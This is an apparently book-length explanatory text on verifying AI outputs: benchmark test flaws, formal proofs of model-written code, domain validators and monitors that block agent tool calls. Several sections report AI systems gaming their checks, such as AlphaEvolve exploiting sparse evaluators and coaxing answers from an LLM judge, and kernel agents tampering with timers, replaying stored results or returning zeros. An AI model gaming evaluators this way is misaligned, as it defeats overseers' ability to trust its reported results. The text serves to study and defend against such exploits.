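In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

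- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. They required particular implementation details and so rejected changes that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked behavior that the description didn't mention.

OpenAI gives an example of each. In a task from the Python tool pylint, a test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A solution that uses any other name fails at the import, before any test of its behavior runs. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, is based on a fix for three problems, but its description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

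The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. This is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Its selection method also favored finding tests that reject correct programs, because a task whose tests accept wrong programs looks easy and would be more likely to be left out of the audit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A separate audit by one person, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names from the original fix.

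Passing tests also doesn't show where a program came from. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Copying matters in a benchmark because the score is supposed to measure the model's ability, but in ordinary use a copied fix may be exactly what the user wants.

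Anyone who uses tests to accept generated code can avoid the pylint and SymPy problems by giving the model every name the tests use and testing only the behavior the request describes.

### How a contract becomes formulas

A verifier for all inputs can't run the program on each of them. Instead, it turns the program and its contract into formulas that contain no loops. Insertion sort shows how. Let x be the original list, a the current list and n its length, with positions counted from 0:

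```
a := x
i := 0
while i < n:
    Insert(a, i)
    i := i + 1
```

`Insert(a, i)` moves the entry at position i to its place among the entries before it. Write ordered(a, k) for "the first k entries of a are in order" and perm(a, b) for "a is a permutation of b". The contracts are:

- **Insert.** The precondition is 0 ≤ i < n ∧ ordered(a, i). If b is the list afterwards, the postcondition is ordered(b, i + 1) ∧ perm(b, a).
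- **The whole sort.** It needs no precondition, because it must work on every list. The postcondition is ordered(a, n) ∧ perm(a, x).

The loop needs an invariant, a statement that holds before every pass and after the last one. Here it is

I(a, i): 0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ ordered(a, i) ∧ perm(a, x).

The verifier then has four formulas to prove for all values of the variables:

1. **Start:** I(x, 0). The first zero entries are in order, and x is a permutation of itself.
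2. **Call:** I(a, i) ∧ i < n ⇒ 0 ≤ i < n ∧ ordered(a, i). Whenever the loop calls `Insert`, the precondition of `Insert` holds.
3. **Step:** I(a, i) ∧ i < n ∧ ordered(b, i + 1) ∧ perm(b, a) ⇒ I(b, i + 1). One pass preserves the invariant. The verifier uses only the postcondition of `Insert`, not its code.
4. **End:** I(a, i) ∧ i ≥ n ⇒ ordered(a, n) ∧ perm(a, x). Since i ≤ n too, i equals n, and the postcondition follows.

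The loop also has to finish, which it does because n − i falls by one on each pass and can't drop below zero. The verifier separately checks the code of `Insert` against its contract.

Dafny and Verus translate a program and its specification into logical formulas, then use a solver to search for a counterexample to each one. If the solver proves that none exists, the formula holds for every possible input, including lists of any length, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

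The method can reject correct programs. If the model leaves perm(a, x) out of the invariant, Formula 4 fails because [0, 0] is in order but isn't a permutation of the input [2, 1]. The program never produces [0, 0] from that input, but the weaker invariant doesn't exclude it. A model that writes verified code must find suitable invariants as well as write correct code.

### How often models succeed

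Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, ran the largest comparison. They gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof, a task they call vericoding. Each model usually had five tries per problem and saw the verifier's error messages between tries. The researchers didn't let models change the specification and rejected solutions that used commands for skipping a proof.

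| Problems solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| By at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| VERINA problems, by at least one model | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| HumanEval problems, by at least one model | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |

*VERINA* (2025) is a set of 189 Lean problems that test code, specifications and proofs separately and together. Bursuc and colleagues translated these problems into Dafny and Verus. They suggest that models scored low in Lean because they had seen it mostly in mathematics. They also suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because its programs use fixed-size numbers, which can overflow.

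A user with a sound verifier could achieve the combined rates by running all nine models and keeping any solution that passes.

Results have improved since these 2025 models. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that repeatedly repairs its code and proofs after reading the verifier's errors. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, or 92.7%.

Progress in Lean is harder to measure because many of the reference specifications were wrong. In *CLEVER* (2025), a model reads a description of a HumanEval problem and writes a formal specification. It must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then write code and prove that the code satisfies the reference. The best system in the original evaluation completed one of the 161 problems.

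In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with newer models that could use Lean's tools and had more time. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems. But they also audited the 161 reference specifications and found errors in 80, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. A common error was to write "P and Q" where the description meant "if P then Q".

When Sosso and colleagues let Claude prove its code against its own specification, it succeeded on 151 (96.2%) of the 157 problems whose fixed parts had no defects, counting only specifications that Claude itself judged valid. The researchers inspected these judgments, but the result is still weaker evidence than a proof against an independent, correct reference.

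Some correct programs cannot yet be proved correct. One CLEVER problem concerns the sequence in the Collatz conjecture, and a full proof of the code depends on that conjecture. Even if the code passes every test, no model can complete the proof until someone settles the conjecture.

Larger programs are also much harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) adapts 43 real software projects to Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent had 90 minutes to implement a whole project and prove all its specifications. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Most of the unproved specifications were about how parts of a project work together, and agents often failed to find the shared invariants needed to prove them.

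In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. The new code ran less efficiently but still met every specification, because none covered speed.

### Correct code with a wrong contract

A high verification rate can mean little. Vempaty and colleagues generated 1,640 programs for HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny proved properties such as termination and valid list access, but nothing general about the answer.

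The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues took from an earlier system, probably explains much of this. Its example program had no postcondition. The example did contain expected results, but Dafny assumes they hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

They then tested their own system, which requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. In ten attempts at each of 687 Rust problems, it produced 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 229 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust may account for some of the failures.

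The other 1,316 programs passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues also checked these programs' contracts, partly by running each postcondition on right and wrong answers. Only 535 programs passed every check. For the other 781, or 59%, the code appeared correct, but the contract was faulty or the check couldn't confirm the contract.

Such contracts can look reasonable. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes one for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The verifier reported no errors, but the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter, so turning b into Q would satisfy it. The precondition also excludes the plus sign, which the function should accept and return unchanged.

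Some specifications are vacuous. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list's length is at least zero, which is always true.

Showing the model the code first can make its contract worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on incorrect programs. When a verifier accepted such a program, the model had more often based the contract on the faulty code than written one that was merely too weak. With GPT-5.5, contracts based on the faulty code made up 82% of these false accepts. A model that writes the contract before it sees the code can't copy the code's mistakes.

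Proving code correct often fails to expose a bad specification. In the CLEVER audit, Claude proved its code correct against 34 of the faulty reference specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated.

Tests can check a program's contract as well as its code. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's contract. A developer can therefore test a sorting method's contract by asking Dafny to prove that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. If the postcondition requires only an ordered output, the proof fails, because an empty list would also satisfy the postcondition. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applied this approach to 110 programs. The tests exposed weak or missing postconditions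 in code that Dafny had accepted.

### The lean-zip case

Even a proof with a sensible specification leaves parts of a running program uncovered. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, an implementation in Lean of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems is that, for every compression level and all data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

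In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to find bugs in a program that had been verified in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that knowing about the proofs wouldn't discourage Claude, and asked it to look for bugs. Claude used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105.8 million inputs, while other tools checked for memory errors.

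They found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip. They did find two bugs elsewhere:

- **A heap overflow in Lean's runtime.** The runtime is the software that manages memory and files for every compiled Lean program. To reserve memory for an array, it added a small fixed amount to the requested size. For an enormous request, the sum exceeded the largest number the machine could hold and wrapped around to a small one. The program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was awaiting approval.
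- **A denial of service in the archive reader.** This part of lean-zip opens ZIP files. It read a size from the file and requested that much memory without comparing it with the file's actual length, so a tiny malicious file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program makes this comparison.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover the archive reader, which had no specification. The overflow was in C++ code that lean-zip runs on, while the theorem is about functions defined in Lean. A compiled program behaves like those functions only if the compiler and runtime work correctly, so the trusted base includes both.

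The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged, just as a function that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order". It covers decompression only for data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can supply any file. The agents had also proved other properties of lean-zip, including some about the compression format.

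The fuzzing results suggest that verification worked where the agents applied it. Testing over a hundred million inputs does not prove that the code has no memory errors, but it is still evidence, since C versions of zlib have had such errors for decades. The post compares the result with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes.

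The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and physical reality. Developers could close the first gap in lean-zip by specifying the archive reader. Extending the proof to the runtime, compiler and processor is harder because it requires a formal description of each. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that the resulting statement may be as hard to review as the original code.

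*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports a later project on liblzma, a compression library written in C. People approved the specifications, agents wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The 22 theorems establish that the parts of the decoder listed in the paper use memory safely, provided that their preconditions hold and the functions they call meet their contracts. The theorems apply to a formal version of the C code, so they don't depend on a runtime like Lean's, but the C compiler must still be trusted. The work also exposed a fault in how the library handled empty input in one of its formats.

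## Checking outputs with domain validators

A domain validator applies the rules or models of a particular field to an output. Most outputs that people act on are not proofs or programs but things such as prescriptions, balance sheets, travel plans and database queries, and people in each field already have ways to catch mistakes in them.

Domain validators perform three grades of checks. A form check confirms that the output has the right parts, such as a number where the dose should be. A consistency check compares the output with written rules or records, such as a dosage limit or a database of court cases. A behavior check runs the output in an executable model, such as a simulator, and examines the result.

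### A medical order that passes and is still wrong

Suppose a doctor asks a model to draft an order for a patient with a sprained ankle, and it writes:

```json
{"drug": "ibuprofen", "dose_mg": 400, "doses_per_day": 3}
```

This is JSON, a common format for structured data. The hospital's schema lists the fields an order must have and the type of value each field can hold. The order has all three fields and the right types, so it passes.

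Suppose a hospital's dosage rule allows at most 400 mg of ibuprofen per dose and 1,200 mg per day. An order for three 400 mg doses a day totals exactly 1,200 mg, so it meets both limits and passes.

But the patient takes warfarin, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting), and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. Neither check could catch this because neither used the patient's medication list. The hospital can add a rule that forbids ibuprofen for anyone on an anticoagulant, but the rule will miss the order if another clinic prescribed the warfarin and nobody updated the record.

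Validators in other fields have similar gaps:

| Validator | What acceptance establishes | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting identity | Assets equal liabilities plus equity | A balance sheet that omits both a loan and the cash it brought in |
| Chemical valence | Every atom has a possible number of bonds | A drug candidate that is poisonous |
| Citation lookup | The cited case exists | A real case that doesn't support the argument |
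| Query execution | The query runs and returns a result | A sales total that includes canceled orders |
| Plan simulator | The plan reaches its goal in the model | A route along a road that closed this morning |

### Constrained decoding

A system can check the form of an output after the model has finished and ask for another attempt if the check fails. Constrained decoding instead stops the model from breaking the format in the first place. Software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are allowed. Then, for each token:

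1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. A parser works out which tokens could come next and still leave some way to complete a valid output.
3. The software masks every other token by setting its probability to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and samples the next token from them.

Suppose the model has written `"doses_per_day": ` and the schema requires a whole number from 1 to 4. The model assigns a probability of 50% to a quotation mark, which would begin a phrase such as "three times", 30% to the number 3, 10% to the number 2, and 10% to other tokens that the grammar forbids. After masking, 3 has a probability of 30/40, or 75%, and 2 has 25%.

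If the software is correct, every finished output fits the grammar. An output cut off by the length limit is invalid, so the system should still parse the result. Rules that link several fields, such as the daily maximum, usually need a separate check.

The mask guarantees that a valid ending exists, but the model may give that ending a low probability. Suppose the drug field allows only "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", each a single token. The model starts with "ibuprofen" 90% of the time, but in 99% of those cases it would continue with "gel", which the schema doesn't allow. It writes "acetaminophen" the other 10% of the time. Without a mask, plain "ibuprofen" would make up 0.9% of its outputs and "acetaminophen" 10%, so about 92% of its valid outputs would be for acetaminophen. With the mask, 90% are for ibuprofen. Constrained decoding has turned the model's most likely order, ibuprofen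 gel, into an order for ibuprofen tablets.

A schema can also force a model to answer when it shouldn't. If the schema permits only orders, a model that would otherwise ask about the patient's other medicines has to write an order. The hospital can avoid this by adding a permitted output such as "needs review".

Studies disagree about how format restrictions affect answer quality. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that they lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. In one task, a model's JSON put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Geng et al. (2025), who created the benchmark JSONSchemaBench, found that constrained decoding improved results by up to 4%. The order of the fields may explain part of the difference. A designer can reduce the risk by letting the model reason in free text and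 constraining only the final answer.

### Rules written by experts

Output in a valid format can still contain false information, so the next step is to compare its contents with a source. HAIMEDA, a system that drafts reports on damaged medical devices, uses different checks for different kinds of content. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) gives an example in which the source contains the identifier BF-1HTJ0 and the date 2024-11-03, while the draft contains BF-1HTJO, with a letter O in place of the zero, and 03.11.2024. The software accepts the date because it is the same day in another format, but flags the identifier.

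Exact comparison doesn't work for free text, so HAIMEDA scores how similar each statement is to the source. A similarity score is weaker evidence than an exact match, since a sentence and its negation can share nearly all their words. The system detected over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented statements. Identifiers are compared exactly, so the errors that led the system to miss some structured details probably occurred earlier, when it searched the text for them.

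HAIMEDA also checks the input before the model writes anything. To draft a description of the damage, it requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If both sets are incomplete, the model doesn't run, so it can't make up a serial number in that case.

In RvLLM, the framework behind the chewing-gum example, each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this also holds". A language model judges whether the text meets each condition, using a description of the condition in English. Ordinary software then applies the rules repeatedly until it finds a contradiction or can derive nothing new.

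When RvLLM derives a new fact, it can query the model about it. For example, one rule is that if x > y and z > 0, then xz > yz. If a model's output states that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, applying the rule with z = 10 gives 151.2 > 152. RvLLM then queries the model on whether this is true, and an answer of "no" contradicts the original output. This exposes the error without any arithmetic on decimals, but RvLLM would miss the error if the model wrongly answered "yes".

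Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on 304 scenarios set on Singapore's railways, 280 of which involved a violation. A research scientist took three days to encode 31 of the 53 regulations. Across 13 models, RvLLM raised the share of violations found by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the most, from 37.0% to 87.2%.

Part of this gain comes from how the study combined results. It counted a violation as found if either the model or RvLLM reported one, so adding RvLLM could never lower the detection rate or the number of false alarms. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of lawful scenarios correctly cleared fell from 100% to 82.6%. With only 24 lawful scenarios in the test, that drop amounts to about four false alarms, which is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in service.

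Zhang and colleagues trace most of the false alarms to the language model that reads the text. In this test, the same model gave the answer and interpreted the scenario for RvLLM, so it could misread a sentence the same way both times. In another test, the smallest Qwen model produced no usable interpretations for 100 questions.

### Checking the rules themselves

A validator with a faulty rule will repeatedly accept the same kind of wrong output. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents CIV-Bench, a benchmark for finding such faults in clinical rules. Its authors work for Waymark, which provides medical and social services.

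One of its cases closely resembles the ibuprofen order. A safety rule disables a drug for patients on an anticoagulant, but a higher-priority rule enables it again. Each rule may look reasonable on its own. The benchmark has 832 items, each with a set of rules and a property that the rules should guarantee. In 612 of them, some input or sequence of events violates the property.

| Method | Violations found, out of 612 | False alarms, out of 220 | Average time per item |
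|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver (Z3) | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

The random tests missed 43 violations because, like property-based tests, they seldom produce a rare combination of conditions or events. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the items and, by majority vote, found 16 of 20 violations but only one of the four that required six conditions to occur together.

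The solver's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark is limited to rule sets small enough to check exhaustively. This limit exists because the researchers established the right answers by trying every possible input or exploring every reachable state. GPT-5.5 matched the solver's verdicts, but the solver also proves that no input violates the rules. That proof still depends on the surrounding software. During the study, a bug briefly caused solver timeouts to count as proofs of safety.

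The researchers also encoded three published guidelines and showed that small copying errors could matter. One guideline calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy if either of two blood pressure readings is severe. When they replaced "or" with "and", the solver found a case where the rules left a patient with one severe reading untreated. Hospitals could run this check each time they change a rule. They would still need to check each order, because a model can put the wrong facts into correct rules.

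### Running a plan before following it

The order of steps in a plan matters, so a validator has to track how each step changes the situation. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. A model proposes moving A onto B. The validator keeps a list of facts about the blocks and a precondition for each action. Moving A requires that nothing is on top of it, so the plan fails at its first step.

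LLM-Modulo, a framework Kambhampati and colleagues described in 2024, uses the same loop of attempts and error messages as an AI prover, but with a set of critics in place of Lean. One critic may simulate the plan's actions, while others check its costs, timing or style. The system accepts a plan only if it passes every critic.

After feedback that C is in the way, the model can revise the plan to move C to the table first. The validator then updates its facts, confirms that A is clear, and accepts the plan. Because the validator checks every step itself, a good explanation isn't enough to get a plan accepted.

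The framework used an established plan validator called VAL and solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of package-delivery problems. These results come from GPT-4, so current models would probably need fewer rounds. On a version of the block problems with misleading action names, the framework solved only about 10%. The validator worked equally well on both versions because it depends on the rules and not on the names, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a correct plan.

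A sound validator guarantees that an accepted plan works in the model of the domain. Someone still has to write that model. If the model omits the weight of the blocks, the validator will accept a plan that requires a robot arm to lift more than it can.

### How a search exploits a validator's gaps

Feedback that helps a model correct its mistakes can also help it find gaps in the validator. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs that search for mathematical objects, an evaluator scores the results, and the system uses the best programs as the starting point for new ones. The system therefore also builds on any programs that score well by exploiting a loophole in the evaluator.

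The method also produces real discoveries. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems and matched them on 36. But *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem.

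One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. Suppose a function f must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function f(x) = −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere between them. A person would be unlikely to submit this function by accident, but a search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest scores can drift toward one like it.

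Georgiev and colleagues had to anticipate other shortcuts when they wrote their evaluators. One problem asks for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from at least four others. Placing corners almost on top of each other makes their distances nearly equal, so the evaluator penalized tiny sides by dividing the error by the square of the shortest side. Another problem asks for infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other. Nearly parallel cylinders could pass because of rounding errors, so the evaluator required the cylinders to meet inside a fixed cube.

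A language model used as an evaluator can also leak the answer. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. The programs came to phrase their questions so that the model sometimes included the function in its reply. The researchers then limited the replies to "yes" and "no", which stopped the model from revealing the function this way, but it still gave wrong answers.

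#### GPU programs that only looked fast

A validator for programs meant to run faster on GPUs, the processors that run AI models, has to check both their results and their speed. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Sakana AI that generates such programs. On 200 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, its programs ran 3.13 times as fast as the standard versions on average, but some had gained false speedups of 50 to 120 times. After the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49.

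The benchmark tested each program on only one input configuration, so a program could pass and still fail on other configurations. Some tasks also had correct outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could be larger than the outputs. If every correct value is below 0.00001 and the check tolerates errors of that size, a program that skips the calculation and returns only zeros passes.

Timing checks can fail too. In an early version of the *CUDA-L1* (2025) system, 82 of 250 generated programs exploited a timing loophole, so much of the measured 18-fold speedup was false.

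Better-defended benchmarks still attract such attempts. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploits were:

| Class of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer doesn't measure it | 100 | 2.5% |
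| Storing correct results and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

These figures include only the exploits that the benchmark's checks caught. Whether the largest class counts as an exploit also depends on the specification. If a user can tolerate less precise results, using lower precision is a legitimate way to save time, so the specification should state the required precision.

### Closing the gaps

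Exact arithmetic removes loopholes that depend on rounding. Computers usually store decimals approximately, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3. An evaluator that requires exact equality will therefore reject some points that lie on a line, while one that allows small errors will accept some that lie just off it. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in one problem by using only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts are fractions. This restriction excludes some arrangements of points and lines that don't fit on such a grid.

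*Improved upper bounds in the moving sofa problem* (2017) uses the same remedy for the problem of finding the largest shape that can turn a corner in a hallway. The sine and cosine of 45 degrees involve the square root of 2, which can't be written as a fraction. The software instead uses an angle of about 44.76 degrees, whose sine and cosine are exactly 119/169 and 120/169. The calculations took several weeks, but mathematicians can use the resulting bounds in a proof.

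Hidden checks make it harder to fit an output to the tests. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 300 hidden inputs drawn at random from the same distribution have only about a 5% chance of all missing the fault. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recommends testing GPU programs on input sizes that the benchmark withheld, which would expose a program that handles only the published sizes, but it doesn't claim that this would eliminate cheating. Hidden inputs become less useful if the search receives a score from them after every attempt, because the scores gradually reveal which outputs score well. Designers should therefore keep some inputs for a final check and never use them to guide the search.

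Independent re-evaluation can expose loopholes in the original validator. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) re-evaluated programs from Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000 GPU programs. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest program listed as correct. If it gamed the benchmark or merely called existing library functions, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They didn't run the programs, so they couldn't confirm the reported speeds. A stronger check would also rerun each program on a separate machine with new inputs and a different timer.

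None of these remedies helps if the score measures the wrong thing. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three mathematical problems, leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the question they want answered.

### Can a validator model the physical world?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of validation to AI systems that affect the physical world. In their design, a world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* applies the design to clinical rules but explicitly doesn't claim to make AI provably safe.

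The ibuprofen order shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Let p be the amount of the drug in the patient's body just after a dose, and r the fraction that remains when the next dose is due. The world model is then

next p = r × p + 400.

Suppose the specification is that p never exceeds 800 mg. If r is at most 0.5 and p is at most 800, the next p is at most 0.5 × 800 + 400 = 800. This proves that if the limit holds after the first dose, it holds after every later dose.

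The proof may still not apply to the patient. If the patient clears the drug slowly and r is 0.8, p rises toward 2,000 mg. If the patient took 600 mg at home shortly before the first dose, p starts at about 1,000 mg. The model also doesn't include warfarin or bleeding, so no proof about p can rule out the danger that makes this order wrong.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, argues that these problems are far worse for the threats that concern AI safety researchers most. A proof applies to a system of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed data on the body's starting state, which nobody can collect. Someone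 would also have to confirm that the machine in use matches the one in the proof.

Dickson compares this with the software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the program would not fail because of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere.

One reply is that Dickson attacks a broader goal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues set. Their examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A synthesizer can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. That check would miss a dangerous new sequence that is not on the list, and it would still depend on the machine working as designed. But it would prevent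 a specific harm, and engineers could state exactly what it covers.

Another reply is that a world model can be useful without being exact. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider conservative limits on risk, which only need to be at least as high as the true value. For the ibuprofen order, a hospital could set r to the highest value measured in any patient. The proof would then cover patients who clear the drug slowly, but the validator would reject many orders that are safe for everyone else. This works when experts can agree on a limit for every quantity that matters. Dickson's objection is strongest when they can't, as with a new virus, because nobody knows which quantities to include.

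## Checking an agent's actions before they run

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as functions that read a database, send email or make payments. The model writes a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments, and ordinary software runs it. Unlike a draft reply, which can be rewritten, a tool call takes effect as soon as it is accepted. The check has to come before the call runs because some effects are hard to reverse, such as a refund that has reached a customer's bank account.

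A monitor is software that compares each proposed call with a policy, then allows or blocks the call. It has a record of the calls that have run but no information about what the agent will propose next, which limits the policies it can enforce.

### Safety and liveness

Suppose the shop wants its agent to pay each refund exactly once. The agent must never pay the same refund twice, which is a safety property (something bad never happens). It must also eventually pay each refund, which is a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

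Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave exact definitions in *Defining Liveness*. They treated an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. Let P be the set of executions that have the property.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Once the agent has paid twice, nothing it does later can change that.
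- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in P. However long the customer has waited, the agent might still pay tomorrow.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "exactly once" combines "at most once" (safety) and "at least once" (liveness).

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that a monitor limited to observing a program's steps and halting it can enforce only safety properties. A violation of a safety property has a first irreversible step, so the monitor can halt the program just before it. The monitor can't enforce "the refund is eventually paid" because an unpaid refund could always be paid later, and halting the agent wouldn't pay the customer.

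Adding a deadline only partly helps. "The refund is paid within five days" is a safety property, because a run has clearly broken it if the fifth day ends without payment. But a monitor can't enforce it by blocking calls, because it can't stop time from passing, as Schneider notes of similar time limits. The monitor could still alert a person on day four.

Other policies can't be judged from a single run. Whether an agent's message leaks a secret file depends on whether the message would have changed if the file had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding an agent to send messages after it reads a file, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

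### A refund issued twice

To enforce "never refund the same order twice", the monitor counts the refunds for each order. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor intercepts a call and works out the state the call would produce. If that state breaks the policy, the monitor blocks the call and keeps the old state. Otherwise the tool runs, and the monitor adopts the new state.

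Here an agent looks up an order for a $40 kettle, refunds it, and then tries to refund it again:

| Call | Refunds before | Refunds if it runs | Decision | Refunds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order(1182)` | 0 | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| `issue_refund(1182, 40)` | 0 | 1 | Allow | 1 |
| `issue_refund(1182, 40)` | 1 | 2 | Block | 1 |

The two refund calls are identical, so a check that used only the call would have to allow both or block both. The monitor can tell them apart because it keeps a count. It can also return the reason for the block, so that the agent tells the customer the money is already on its way instead of retrying the refund.

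### Monitors that hold back or change actions

Some monitors can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as allow an action or halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker model these monitors as edit automata in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged. Transparency corresponds to completeness in other verifiers.

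A policy that a manager must eventually confirm every refund isn't a safety property, because a run with an unconfirmed refund violates the policy, but a later confirmation can still correct this. An edit automaton can enforce the policy by holding back the refund while the agent continues as if the payment had gone through. The monitor releases the refund and the confirmation together if the confirmation arrives, and otherwise never issues the refund.

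This works only if the agent can continue without the real result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a monitor that must decide on each call immediately can't enforce the confirmation policy transparently. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it also interferes with runs in which the manager would have confirmed. The shop can avoid the problem by requiring confirmation first, since "no refund without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property.

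### Policy languages

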